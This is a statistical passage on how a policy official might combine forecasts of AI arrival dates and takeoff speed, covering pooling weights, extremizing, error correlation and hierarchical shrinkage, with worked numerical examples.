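Research from 2025 doesn't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's finding that better algorithms alone don't make the next improvement easy enough for progress to accelerate, so any acceleration has to come from a further loop, such as AI doing the research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. That matters for takeoff because millions of AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times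 as fast by 2029.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to compare the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rising difficulty of research. AI can pass the critical value before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid below it, for example when companies buy more chips. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that takeoff will be fast.

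Self-sustaining progress might also stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. An office worker might notice little change in either case, so the official should give a fast takeoff in office work a lower probability than self-sustaining progress in AI research.

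She can use these estimates to set the weights in her linear pool. Suppose A's forecast describes what will happen if the feedback is strong, and B's describes what will happen if it is weak. A's weight is then her probability that the feedback is strong. If she puts that at 40% after reading Cunningham and colleagues, the pooled probability of "early and fast" is 0.4 × 56% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 24%.

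### Why subtracting medians gives no takeoff forecast

The median time between two events can't be calculated from the median date of each, or even from the full distribution of each date. For example, Metaculus' medians for a "weakly general" AI system and a general one were at one point September 2027 and November 2030, but this doesn't imply that forecasters expected a takeoff of 38 months.

In this invented example, forecasters C and D each consider three histories equally likely:

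| Weakly general AI | General AI, according to C | Gap | General AI, according to D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | May 2027 | 2 months | May 2027 | 2 months |
| September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months | November 2035 | 98 months |
| September 2030 | November 2035 | 62 months | November 2030 | 2 months |

C and D would enter the same forecasts on Metaculus, because both give the same three dates for weakly general AI and the same three for general AI. Their medians also match the site's. Yet C's median takeoff is 38 months and D's is 2 months. Their forecasts differ only in which date for weakly general AI goes with which date for general AI, and that information is lost when people answer the two questions separately.

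Drawing a date at random from each distribution doesn't recover the gap between them, because in two of the nine possible pairs general AI would arrive before weakly general AI. The difference between the mean dates does always equal the mean gap, which is 34 months for both C and D. But Metaculus publishes medians, and the mean date doesn't exist if there is any chance that AI never reaches the milestone.

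The robotics condition in Metaculus' definition is also a problem, because a long gap could mean that robots are improving slowly while AI has long been able to do office work. Different people may also answer the two questions.

The Metaculus forecast of 42.2 months from weak AGI to superintelligence avoids the subtraction, but it doesn't link takeoff speed to arrival date. To link them, Metaculus would have to ask how long takeoff will last if weak AGI arrives before, say, 2028, and how long if it arrives later.

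### A small family of models

Few people have built quantitative models of takeoff, and most of the models are related. Davidson extended Cotra's biological anchors. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for his model, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch's later model, GATE, sets the requirement for AGI in the same way as Davidson's. Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI Futures Model, wrote most of the passage that introduces Davidson's framework in Davidson's own summary. Cunningham and colleagues build on another paper that Davidson co-wrote and take several inputs from Epoch.

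The models also have an equation in common, or close variants of it. In a simple form from the economics of innovation,

improvement in algorithms per year = (research effort)^λ × (current level)^(1−β),

where λ measures how much more a larger research effort achieves at once and β how much harder each advance makes the next. The return to research *r* is λ/β. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with the quality of its algorithms, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is the ratio *b* again. The model behind *AI 2027* used values of *r* of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, which give a *b* of 0.78 and 0.64. The newer model's median *b* of 1.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. Most of the disagreement about whether takeoff speeds up or slows down thus comes down to a number or two that nobody has measured well.

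Arrival dates can be just as sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own model. One of the 33 determines whether each doubling of the task length that AI can handle is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Pooling versions of the model that all use the same value for it would repeat the flaw in Cotra's table, whose rows shared one growth forecast.

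Some possible errors would affect nearly every model in the pool. Neither Davidson's model nor the AI Futures Model treats data as a separate input, so neither can show progress stalling for lack of it. The models also mostly assume that better algorithms are as good as more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements to algorithms pay off mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version, capability is

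C = min(A, T) × T,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computation used in training. If *T* stops growing, *C* can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Past data would hide this limit, because algorithms and chips improved together, and all the models would then predict takeoffs that are too fast. They could also err in the other direction, since the AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

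Davidson's median takeoff was about three years, and Lifland gives a 60% probability to a takeoff of less than three years. These similar results don't independently confirm each other, because both models rely on the same kind of equation and they measure takeoff between different milestones.

As with versions of a single model, the official should give the family one weight and divide it among the members. She should also add a branch for the possibility that the shared equation is wrong. Suppose three models give probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50% for a takeoff of less than three years. Their average is 40%, and adding a fourth model of the same kind might not change it. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the equation is wrong, and only a 10% chance of a fast takeoff in that case, her own probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%. The models also use the equation to forecast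 arrival, so she has to change the arrival dates in that branch too. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test such models against outcomes. Until someone does, she has to rely on her own judgement for the 25%.

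## Treating forecasts as evidence, and what correlation costs

An average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it. If three people each give a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by the end of 2030, every pooling rule described so far returns 30%. But the official may have good reason to settle on a much higher probability, for example if she began at 10% and each of the three has found a different piece of evidence that she hadn't seen. To decide how much higher, she has to treat the forecasts as evidence about the event, much like thermometer readings are evidence about the temperature.

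The decision analyst Peter Morris set out this approach in the 1970s, and the statisticians Robert Winkler, Dennis Lindley and Simon French developed it.

### What a single forecast adds

Morris' *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that a decision maker consulting one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probability for each outcome by her own, then rescale the results to sum to one. If she gives an event 20% and the expert gives it 30%, the products are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "no". Her new probability is therefore 0.06/0.62, or about 10%.

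This result is odd because the official's probability went down even though the expert thought the event more likely than she did. The rule suits an expert who started at 50%, with no opinion, and came down to 30% because of evidence the official doesn't have. But an expert who started at the official's low base rate and came up to 30% has found evidence for the event. The official needs to know where the expert started, because the evidence is the change from that starting point.

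Write L₀ for the log odds of a starting point that everyone shares, and L₁, …, Lₙ for the log odds of the forecasts. If each forecaster has separate evidence, the changes add up:

combined log odds = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀).

"Separate" here means independent given the outcome. The forecasters may all lean the same way because the event is coming, but once we know the outcome, one forecaster's evidence must not help us predict another's.

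If the official starts at 10%, L₀ is −2.20. A forecast of 30% has log odds of −0.85, a change of +1.35. Three such changes bring her to −2.20 + 4.05 = +1.85, or 86%. If all three forecasters read the same document and nothing else, she should count the change only once and say 30%.

Most real cases fall in between. Statisticians call the general version, in which each forecaster holds part of the available evidence and the parts overlap, the partial information framework. In a simple case, a share *s* of each forecaster's change comes from evidence that all of them have, and the rest is private. The official should count the shared part once and the private parts separately, which gives

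combined log odds = L₀ + d × (average log odds − L₀), with d = n − (n − 1)s.

| Share of the evidence that all three forecasters have | d | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 86% |
| One third | 2.33 | 72% |
| Two thirds | 1.67 | 51% |
| All | 1 | 30% |

The factor *d* sets how far to extremize. When *d* is 1, the formula is the geometric mean of odds, which averages the forecasters' evidence. Unless the forecasters know exactly the same things, the formula should add up their evidence instead.

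### Choosing the starting point

The direction of extremizing depends on where the forecasters started. If they started at 50%, the same three forecasts of 30%, based on separate evidence, combine to 7%, because each forecaster moved down. If they started at 30%, the combined forecast is still 30%, because the evidence didn't change anyone's probability. Advice to push probabilities "towards 0% or 100%" assumes a starting point of 50%, which is rarely sensible for an AI milestone in a given year.

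The starting point also has to include everything that all the forecasters know. Davidson's semi-informative priors leave out all evidence about what AI systems can do, and every forecaster has seen that evidence. If the official started from his 8% and added up ten forecasters' changes, she would count the same benchmark scores ten times. The same happens with new evidence. If all three forecasters update on METR's assessment, which she thinks multiplies the odds by 6, and she leaves L₀ unchanged, then with a *d* of 3 she multiplies the odds by 6³ = 216.

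If she updates L₀ as well, the problem disappears. The formula raises the starting odds to the power 1 − d and the odds from each forecast to the power d/n. These powers add up to one, so a likelihood ratio of 6 that everybody accepts multiplies the combined odds by 6. The formula is therefore externally Bayesian, but only if the starting point counts as one of the forecasts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives a weighted logarithmic pool with this property by modelling the experts' probabilities as data, and solves the cases of independent and exchangeable experts.

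It's hard to say what the starting point is for AI timelines, because forecasters don't publish what they would have thought before they looked at the evidence, and they may not know. The official could ask them which evidence moved them most, and by how much. Two forecasters provide more evidence together if one names METR's assessment and the other names something they saw at work than if both name METR's assessment.

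### A factor for someone who knows nothing about the overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an extremizing factor that works reasonably well however the evidence overlaps. They begin with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each see one toss. A person who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would estimate 3/4. Getting from 2/3 to 3/4 requires multiplying the distance from the starting estimate of 1/2 by 1.5.

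Their rule applies the factor to the average itself and not to its log odds:

combined = starting point + d × (average − starting point).

Someone who has seen all the evidence would have a lower squared error than someone who repeats the starting point. A rule's score is the share of that improvement it achieves. The extremizing factor is chosen to give the highest guaranteed score. It is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.42 for three, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the crowd grows. With seven forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 14% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 25%, and extremizing the average guarantees 31%.

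For the three forecasts of 30%, the rule gives 10% + 1.42 × 20%, or 38%. This is far below the 86% for separate evidence because the factor also has to work reasonably well when the evidence is the same. Neyman and Roughgarden show how much accuracy this compromise loses. Suppose ten people each see one random number and the task is to estimate the sum of the ten numbers. The right factor is 10 if the numbers are independent and 1 if all ten people have seen the same number. The best single factor for both cases is 1.82, which achieves only a third of the possible improvement in either.

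Their guarantee requires that evidence has diminishing returns, which roughly means that a new piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has others. This condition fails if, for example, two people each look at one of two hidden coins and forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50%, and any rule that uses only their forecasts can do no better, even though together they know the answer. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes the setting as one where an adversary chooses what the experts know, subject to the diminishing-returns condition.

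The rule can also return impossible probabilities. Three forecasts of 80% with a starting point of 10% give 109%. Applying the factor to the log odds avoids that, and seems to work in practice, though the theorem doesn't cover it. A follow-up to the 2021 Metaculus comparison tried it on 899 resolved questions, with extra weight on recent forecasts. Extremizing away from 50% improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.116 to 0.111. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106, though nobody could have known that share exactly in advance. Forecasters can estimate a base rate for Metaculus from hundreds of resolved questions, but they have no such record for an AI milestone that has never been reached.

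### Weights for forecasts of dates

For dates, the usual approach is to model each forecast as the truth plus an error. Let θ be the logarithm of the number of years until the milestone, and yᵢ the logarithm of the number of years to forecaster *i*'s median date. Then

yᵢ = θ + eᵢ.

Logarithms are convenient because they give forecasts of 10 and 40 years the same size of error when the truth is 20, since both are wrong by a factor of two. The errors eᵢ follow bell curves centred on zero. The covariance matrix Σ contains their variances and covariances. Its entry for two different forecasters *i* and *j* is ρσᵢσⱼ, where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of their errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors.

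If the official has no prior opinion about θ, Bayes' rule gives her a bell curve. Its centre is a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1),

and its variance is 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1). Here **1** is a column of ones, the raised T turns it into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The numerator gives each forecaster a score that is high if their errors are small and unlike other people's errors. The denominator makes the scores add up to one.

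For two forecasters, the first one's weight is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose, working in plain years for simplicity, that one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of one year and the other's have a standard deviation of two. If the errors are independent, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With ρ = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0, so the official should ignore the second forecaster. With ρ = 0.8, they are

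w₁ = (4 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33 and w₂ = −0.33.

If the better forecaster says 10 years and the other says 13, the combined estimate is 1.33 × 10 − 0.33 × 13 = 9 years, which is earlier than either forecast.

This happens because the two forecasters usually miss in the same direction, and the second usually misses by more. So when the second forecast is later than the first, both are probably too late. On average, the better forecaster's error is a third of the gap between the two forecasts, or one year in this case. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89 years, compared with 1 for the better forecaster alone.

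The gain from a negative weight is small and depends on knowing ρ, which is a better objection than the awkwardness of telling a minister that a forecast of 13 years is a reason to expect AI sooner. If the true correlation is below about 0.69, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 do worse than ignoring the second forecaster, and if it is zero, they give a standard deviation of 1.49 years. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which develops the normal model for forecasters whose errors depend on one another, also finds that the result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. An official who has only a rough idea of ρ should set negative weights to zero.

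### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

If all the forecasters have the same σ and every pair has the same ρ, as they would for someone who considers them exchangeable, the weights are equal. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

A group of *m* independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters,

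m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, traces this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

| ρ | 6 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,580 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | 1,580 | none |
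| 0.01 | 5.7 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

AI Impacts' latest survey has 1,580 respondents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as about 3.3 independent people. Even a correlation of 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, reduces the equivalent number of independent people to 94. Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low".

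Correlation between respondents' errors makes the date much less certain. Suppose each respondent's error has a σ of 1 on the log scale, so an error of nearly a factor of three is normal. The survey's median for HLMI is 2042, about 15.6 years from late November 2026. If the errors were independent, the 80% interval would be that date plus or minus six months, but with ρ = 0.3 it runs from 8 to 31 years. Like the interval for independent errors, the bootstrap band in earlier plots of the survey is narrow because it leaves out any error that all the respondents share.

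By the same formula, inviting a million researchers instead of 1,580 would raise the effective number by about 0.005, while adding one person who is as good as a typical respondent, but whose errors are independent of the group's, would raise it by 1. Broomell and Budescu cite Robin Hogarth's similar finding that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better record. The simple formula no longer applies when some pairs of forecasters are more closely correlated than others, but Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that one can still put upper and lower limits on the effective number.

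The official can also use the effective number to decide how far to extremize. If the forecasters' evidence about a yes-or-no event has the normal form used here, with the same ρ for every pair, the factor *d* for the average log odds equals the effective number. For three forecasts of 30% with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the combined probability is 58%. In a large crowd, a factor of √3 would be right if ρ were about 0.58.

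### Where the correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu model each expert's forecast as a weighted average of several cues plus some noise. In their model, two experts' forecasts are more alike if the experts weight the cues similarly, and less alike if the forecasts are noisy. Correlation between the cues is also central, and makes the forecasts more alike. Suppose one forecaster looks only at the length of tasks that AI can complete and another only at the revenue of AI companies. If those two cues have a correlation of 0.6, noise-free forecasts based on them also have a correlation of 0.6, even though the forecasters share no data.

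In the studies that Broomell and Budescu review, different people's estimates are highly correlated. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

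The official shouldn't put these numbers into the formula for the effective number as they stand, because they measure how similar the forecasts are across many cases, whereas Clemen and Winkler's ρ is the correlation between errors. Only the formula for errors gives the right width for her interval, although Broomell and Budescu treat it as essentially equivalent to the one for forecasts, and the two have the same mathematical form.

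### Why one round of forecasts cannot reveal ρ

It would be natural to estimate ρ from the forecasts themselves, since forecasters who depend on one another heavily ought to give similar dates. To see why this fails, split each error into a part that everyone shares and a part of the forecaster's own:

yᵢ = θ + c + uᵢ.

The shared error *c* has variance ρσ², and each individual error uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². When the official subtracts one forecast from another, both θ and *c* drop out. However many forecasts she has, the differences between them tell her only about the individual errors. The expected variance of the forecasts around their own average is therefore

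σ²(1 − ρ).

A variance of 0.40, for instance, could come from moderately accurate forecasters with independent errors, or from very inaccurate ones who mostly share the same error. More respondents would make the 0.40 estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help separate σ from ρ.

Four of the forecasts for general AI show how much this matters. Metaculus' median, from a July 2026 listing, is October 2032, which is 5.8 years from late November 2026. Counted from the same date, the median for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey is 15.6 years away, and the medians of FRI's superforecasters and experts are 20.6 and 23.6 years away. The forecasts are for four different events, and FRI's medians also assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so the calculation only illustrates the method.

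The logarithms of these waiting times have an average that corresponds to 14.5 years, and a variance of about 0.40. The official can explain that variance with any value of ρ below 1, as long as she chooses σ to match:

| ρ | σ | Effective number | 80% interval, in years | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 4 | 10–22 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 7–28 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 6–36 | 26% |
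| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.2 | 3–77 | 36% |

All four rows have the same centre and fit the forecasts equally well. With ρ = 0, general AI has an 80% chance of arriving between mid-2036 and mid-2048, and a less than 0.01% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. With ρ = 0.8, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 17%, and the 80% interval extends past 2100. An official deciding whether to plan for early arrival would make opposite decisions in these two cases.

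The range in the first row is too narrow even if the errors are independent, because four numbers give only a rough estimate of a variance. Correcting for this widens the range to about 9–24 years. The different definitions also make the range wider than it should be, because they make the forecasts differ for reasons other than error. A model with separate shared errors for surveys, platforms and panels would be more realistic, but it would require estimating more correlations.

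The centre stays at 14.5 years only because the official has assumed she has no opinion of her own. Suppose instead that, from evidence the forecasters didn't use, she expects general AI in 30 years, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. If the forecasts are independent, they get 91% of the weight and her median becomes 15.5 years. If ρ is 0.8, they get 37% and her median becomes 23 years, so the correlation now moves the date by more than seven years.

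The widths of forecasters' distributions probably don't reveal ρ either. If a forecaster is calibrated, the width of their distribution shows how large their errors typically are. That would give the official σ, and she could then work out ρ from the spread of the medians. In FRI's panel, the experts disagree with each other about as much as each is uncertain. If their stated widths were right, σ²(1 − ρ) would equal σ², so ρ would be zero. A hundred such experts together would then be ten times as precise as any one of them, which is hard to believe of people who have read the same papers and watched the same systems. More likely, their distributions are too narrow and σ is larger than they think.

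To separate the two, the official needs cases where she can compare the forecasts with the truth. Until she has enough of them, she has to assume a value for ρ. She should calculate her interval for several values of ρ and show the intervals side by side, as in the table, because a single interval would hide the assumption that matters most.

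## Hierarchical models and shrinkage

Using a single value of ρ for every pair of forecasters ignores the groups the official's forecasters come from: AI researchers who answered a survey, superforecasters on a panel, and a few people who build models. Members of a group usually have more in common with each other than with outsiders. A hierarchical model allows for this by describing how forecasters vary within a group and how groups vary around a common average. It also lets the official correct a small group's average by pulling it towards those of the other groups, which statisticians call shrinkage.

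### How exchangeability leads to a hierarchy

Suppose the official could ask an endless line of forecasters whether AI will do most office work by 2035, and each answered yes or no. If she considers the forecasters exchangeable, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that she must expect their answers to behave like tosses of one coin whose bias she doesn't know. The bias is the share of forecasters who would say yes in the long run. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes this form of belief as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments.

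Suppose she thinks this share is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. The first forecaster then has a 50% chance of saying yes. If he does, a share of 80% becomes four times as credible as a share of 20%, and the chance that the second forecaster says yes rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. She can learn about the second answer from the first only because she doesn't know the share; if she knew it, the answers would be independent.

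For dates, an unknown distribution replaces the unknown share, and each forecaster's date is an independent draw from that distribution. The theorem doesn't determine the distribution's shape, and it strictly holds only for infinite sequences. If exactly one member of a two-person panel will say yes and the official can't guess which, the two are exchangeable, but no coin, whatever its bias, is certain to land heads exactly once in two flips. The difference between a finite and an infinite sequence is negligible in a survey of hundreds.

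Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, explains that a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, leads to hierarchical models. The official might swap one superforecaster for another but not for a modeller. If she also has no reason to expect earlier dates from one group than from another, the groups are exchangeable too, and she can apply the theorem again. Each group's average is then a draw from a population of group averages.

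Let yᵢⱼ be the logarithm of the number of years until the median date of forecaster *i* in group *j*. The model is

yᵢⱼ = μ + vⱼ + uᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average over all groups, vⱼ is group *j*'s departure from it, and uᵢⱼ is the forecaster's departure from their group. The departures follow bell curves centred on zero, with variance τ² between groups and σ² within them.

Survey answers fit the logarithmic scale fairly well. In 2023, the median answer was 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. Adamczewski reports that 15% of respondents said 7 years or fewer and 15% said 50 or more. The median is 2.9 times the early answer, and the late answer is 2.5 times the median, so the answers are nearly symmetrical on this scale. If their logarithms are normally distributed, the within-group variance is about 0.9.

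### Shrinking a small group's average

Suppose eight modellers give dates that average 6 years from now, while the average over all groups is 14.5 years. (All averages here are averages of logarithms.) The eight may have come out early because modellers in general expect AI early, or because the official happened to reach the early ones. The weight she should put on the group's own average is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

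With σ² = 0.64 and τ² = 0.16, the weight on the modellers' own average is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67. The other 0.33 goes to the overall average, so the estimate for modellers as a whole becomes 8.0 years. This is called partial pooling because the result lies between the 6 years from treating the groups separately and the 14.5 years from ignoring the groups.

If she had asked only one modeller, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 12.2 years. With a hundred modellers, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate 6.2 years. Shrinkage therefore changes the estimate a lot when it comes from a handful of modellers, but barely changes it when it comes from a survey of 1,580 researchers.

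The official doesn't know τ², but she can estimate it from how far apart the groups are, which is called empirical Bayes. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) uses this approach to explain a surprising result that James and Stein published in 1961. When someone estimates several averages at once, shrinking them all gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. If the estimates are shrunk toward their own overall average, the guarantee requires at least four averages. In the paper's examples, which include baseball players' batting averages, shrinkage cut the squared error by more than half.

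The guarantee covers the total error, not the error of each estimate. A group that really holds unusual views will get a worse estimate after shrinkage, and that may be the group the official cares about most.

With few groups, τ² is also hard to estimate. The four medians for general AI used earlier, from Metaculus, AI Impacts and FRI's two groups, have a variance of 0.40 on the log scale. Even if the groups' averages are normally distributed, a 90% interval for the true τ² runs from 0.15 to 3.4. With a within-group variance of 0.9, the weight on the average of eight people from a new group could then be from 0.58 to 0.97. A fully Bayesian analyst would put a prior on τ² and average over these values. With only four groups, the answer would depend largely on that prior.

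### What more respondents cannot tell her

So far the model describes only forecasters' beliefs about AI. As the official adds respondents, she learns μ, the average of those beliefs, more precisely. If the forecasters are all ten years too late, a larger survey will make her more confident in a date that is ten years too late.

To forecast the arrival itself, she has to add the error that all forecasters share. Let θ again be the logarithm of the true number of years, and write

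μ = θ + c,

where *c* follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance κ². If she has no other information about θ, then with *J* groups of *n* forecasters her variance for the arrival date is

(τ² + σ²/n)/J + κ².

More forecasters per group reduce σ²/n, and more groups reduce the whole first term, but neither affects κ². The table uses the same σ² and τ² as before, a centre of 14.5 years, and κ² = 0.25. With this κ², a typical error for the average forecaster is a factor of 1.6.

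| Forecasters | 80% interval for the average belief, in years | 80% interval for the arrival, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 8 | 11–20 | 7–30 |
| 4 groups of 1,000 | 11–19 | 7–29 |
| 40 groups of 8 | 13–16 | 8–28 |
| 40 groups of 1,000 | 13–16 | 8–28 |

Increasing the number of forecasters from 32 to 40,000 moves the late end of the arrival interval about two years earlier. The problem is easy to miss because software that fits a hierarchical model without *c* still returns a neat interval for μ, which an analyst can mistake for a forecast of when AI will arrive.

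The model also replaces the single ρ with two correlations. With these variances, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is (0.25 + 0.16)/1.05 = 0.39 if they are in the same group and 0.25/1.05 = 0.24 if they are in different groups. She can estimate σ² and τ² from the forecasts, but she has to assume κ², as she did ρ.

### Who belongs in which group

AI researchers, superforecasters and modellers are not exchangeable, because each group is likely to make different kinds of errors. Most researchers have no practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have plenty, but mainly on questions that resolve within a few years and are unrelated to AI. Modellers share equations and are drawn from people who already thought the question worth years of work.

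Exchangeability within groups is easier to defend, but it can also fail. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and looked for characteristics that predicted their HLMI dates. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked to name a probability for each year. On the log scale, that is a difference of 0.84, about twice the typical gap between a group and the overall average in the worked example. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America, but when the analysis also included features of the survey, only the question wording was a significant predictor.

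The official can fix this by adding a term for question wording to her model. She then has to assume only that respondents who answered the same version of the question are exchangeable. She can't use such a term to correct for people who never answered. Only 20% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted for their main sample replied. Those who replied were more likely to work in universities and had weaker publication and citation records than those who didn't.

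Her choice of groups also determines how much weight each forecaster gets. The estimate of μ weights each group's average in proportion to 1/(τ² + σ²/n), which hardly grows once a group has a few dozen members. With τ² = 0.40 and σ² = 0.9, the AI Futures Project's November update, which has six authors, would get almost three quarters as much weight as AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers if she treated those six as a separate group.

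If the Metaculus, AI Impacts and two FRI medians count equally, their centre is 14.5 years. If she treats FRI's experts and superforecasters as one group, because they answer the same questions on the same panel, the centre moves to 12.6 years. If she keeps them separate and adds the six authors as a fifth group, using a date of late 2027 for TED-AI, it moves to 8.6 years and the variance between groups rises from 0.40 to 1.6. As before, the dates only illustrate the method. The centre moves even though no forecaster has changed their mind. Since shared errors do the most damage, she should group people by what could make them wrong together, such as a common model or wording, and then check whether another reasonable grouping would change her decision.

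### Hierarchical models of AI progress

Researchers have fitted hierarchical models to measurements of AI capability, but apparently not yet to forecasts of arrival dates. The regression by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a hierarchical model for experts who give probabilities only occasionally, which could suit timeline forecasts made months or years apart.

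Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR summarises each system by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the system completes half the time. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. In the hierarchical version of their model, a task's difficulty for AI is

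difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect,

so families correspond to the official's groups and tasks to her forecasters. The model doesn't treat 20 tasks from one family as 20 independent tests.

Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Timeline models that extrapolate METR's horizons may overstate how fast systems were improving if their trend is fitted partly to systems in this flat region. Outside it, the relation between difficulty and task length is close to a straight line, and the finding is compatible with overall exponential growth in horizons.

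*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best systems had been gaining 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend by three years gives a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper acknowledges that this extrapolation ignores what drives the trend, which could slow down, or speed up if AI helps with research. Either change would make every forecast based on the trend wrong in the same direction, so anyone who uses the interval for timelines has to add a term like *c* to it.

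### When to shrink a probability and when to extremize it

The official can also shrink a pooled probability towards a base rate. Satopää (2021), in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, notes that forecasters may disagree because they have different evidence or because their judgements are noisy. His method treats disagreement as noise when there is more of it than different evidence could explain.

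Differences in evidence can explain only so much disagreement between forecasters. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 90%. On every such question, one of them turns out badly wrong. Two calibrated forecasters can't often be badly wrong, and with these numbers they could be that far apart on at most about 2% of questions. If a panel disagrees this much all the time, some members must be responding to something other than evidence.

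In a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, Satopää's method improved on the Brier score of the simple average by around 20%, almost entirely through better calibration. But the user has to supply the base rate along with the forecasts in Satopää's software package, *braggR*. For an AI milestone, the base rate is unknown, which also makes extremizing difficult.

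Shrinking and extremizing are in fact the same operation, with a factor *d* above 1 for extremizing and below 1 for shrinking. Let *r* be the share of the variation in forecasters' changes that comes from evidence, the rest being noise of their own. As an approximation, *d* is *nr* if everyone has separate evidence, and

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

if everyone has the same evidence. For three forecasters with a starting point of 10% and odds that average out at 30%, this gives:

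| | No noise | Half noise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | d = 3, 86% | d = 1.5, 46% |
| The same evidence | d = 1, 30% | d = 0.75, 23% |

So she should extremize when forecasters have different information and weigh it carefully, and shrink when a few people give noisy estimates based on the same facts.

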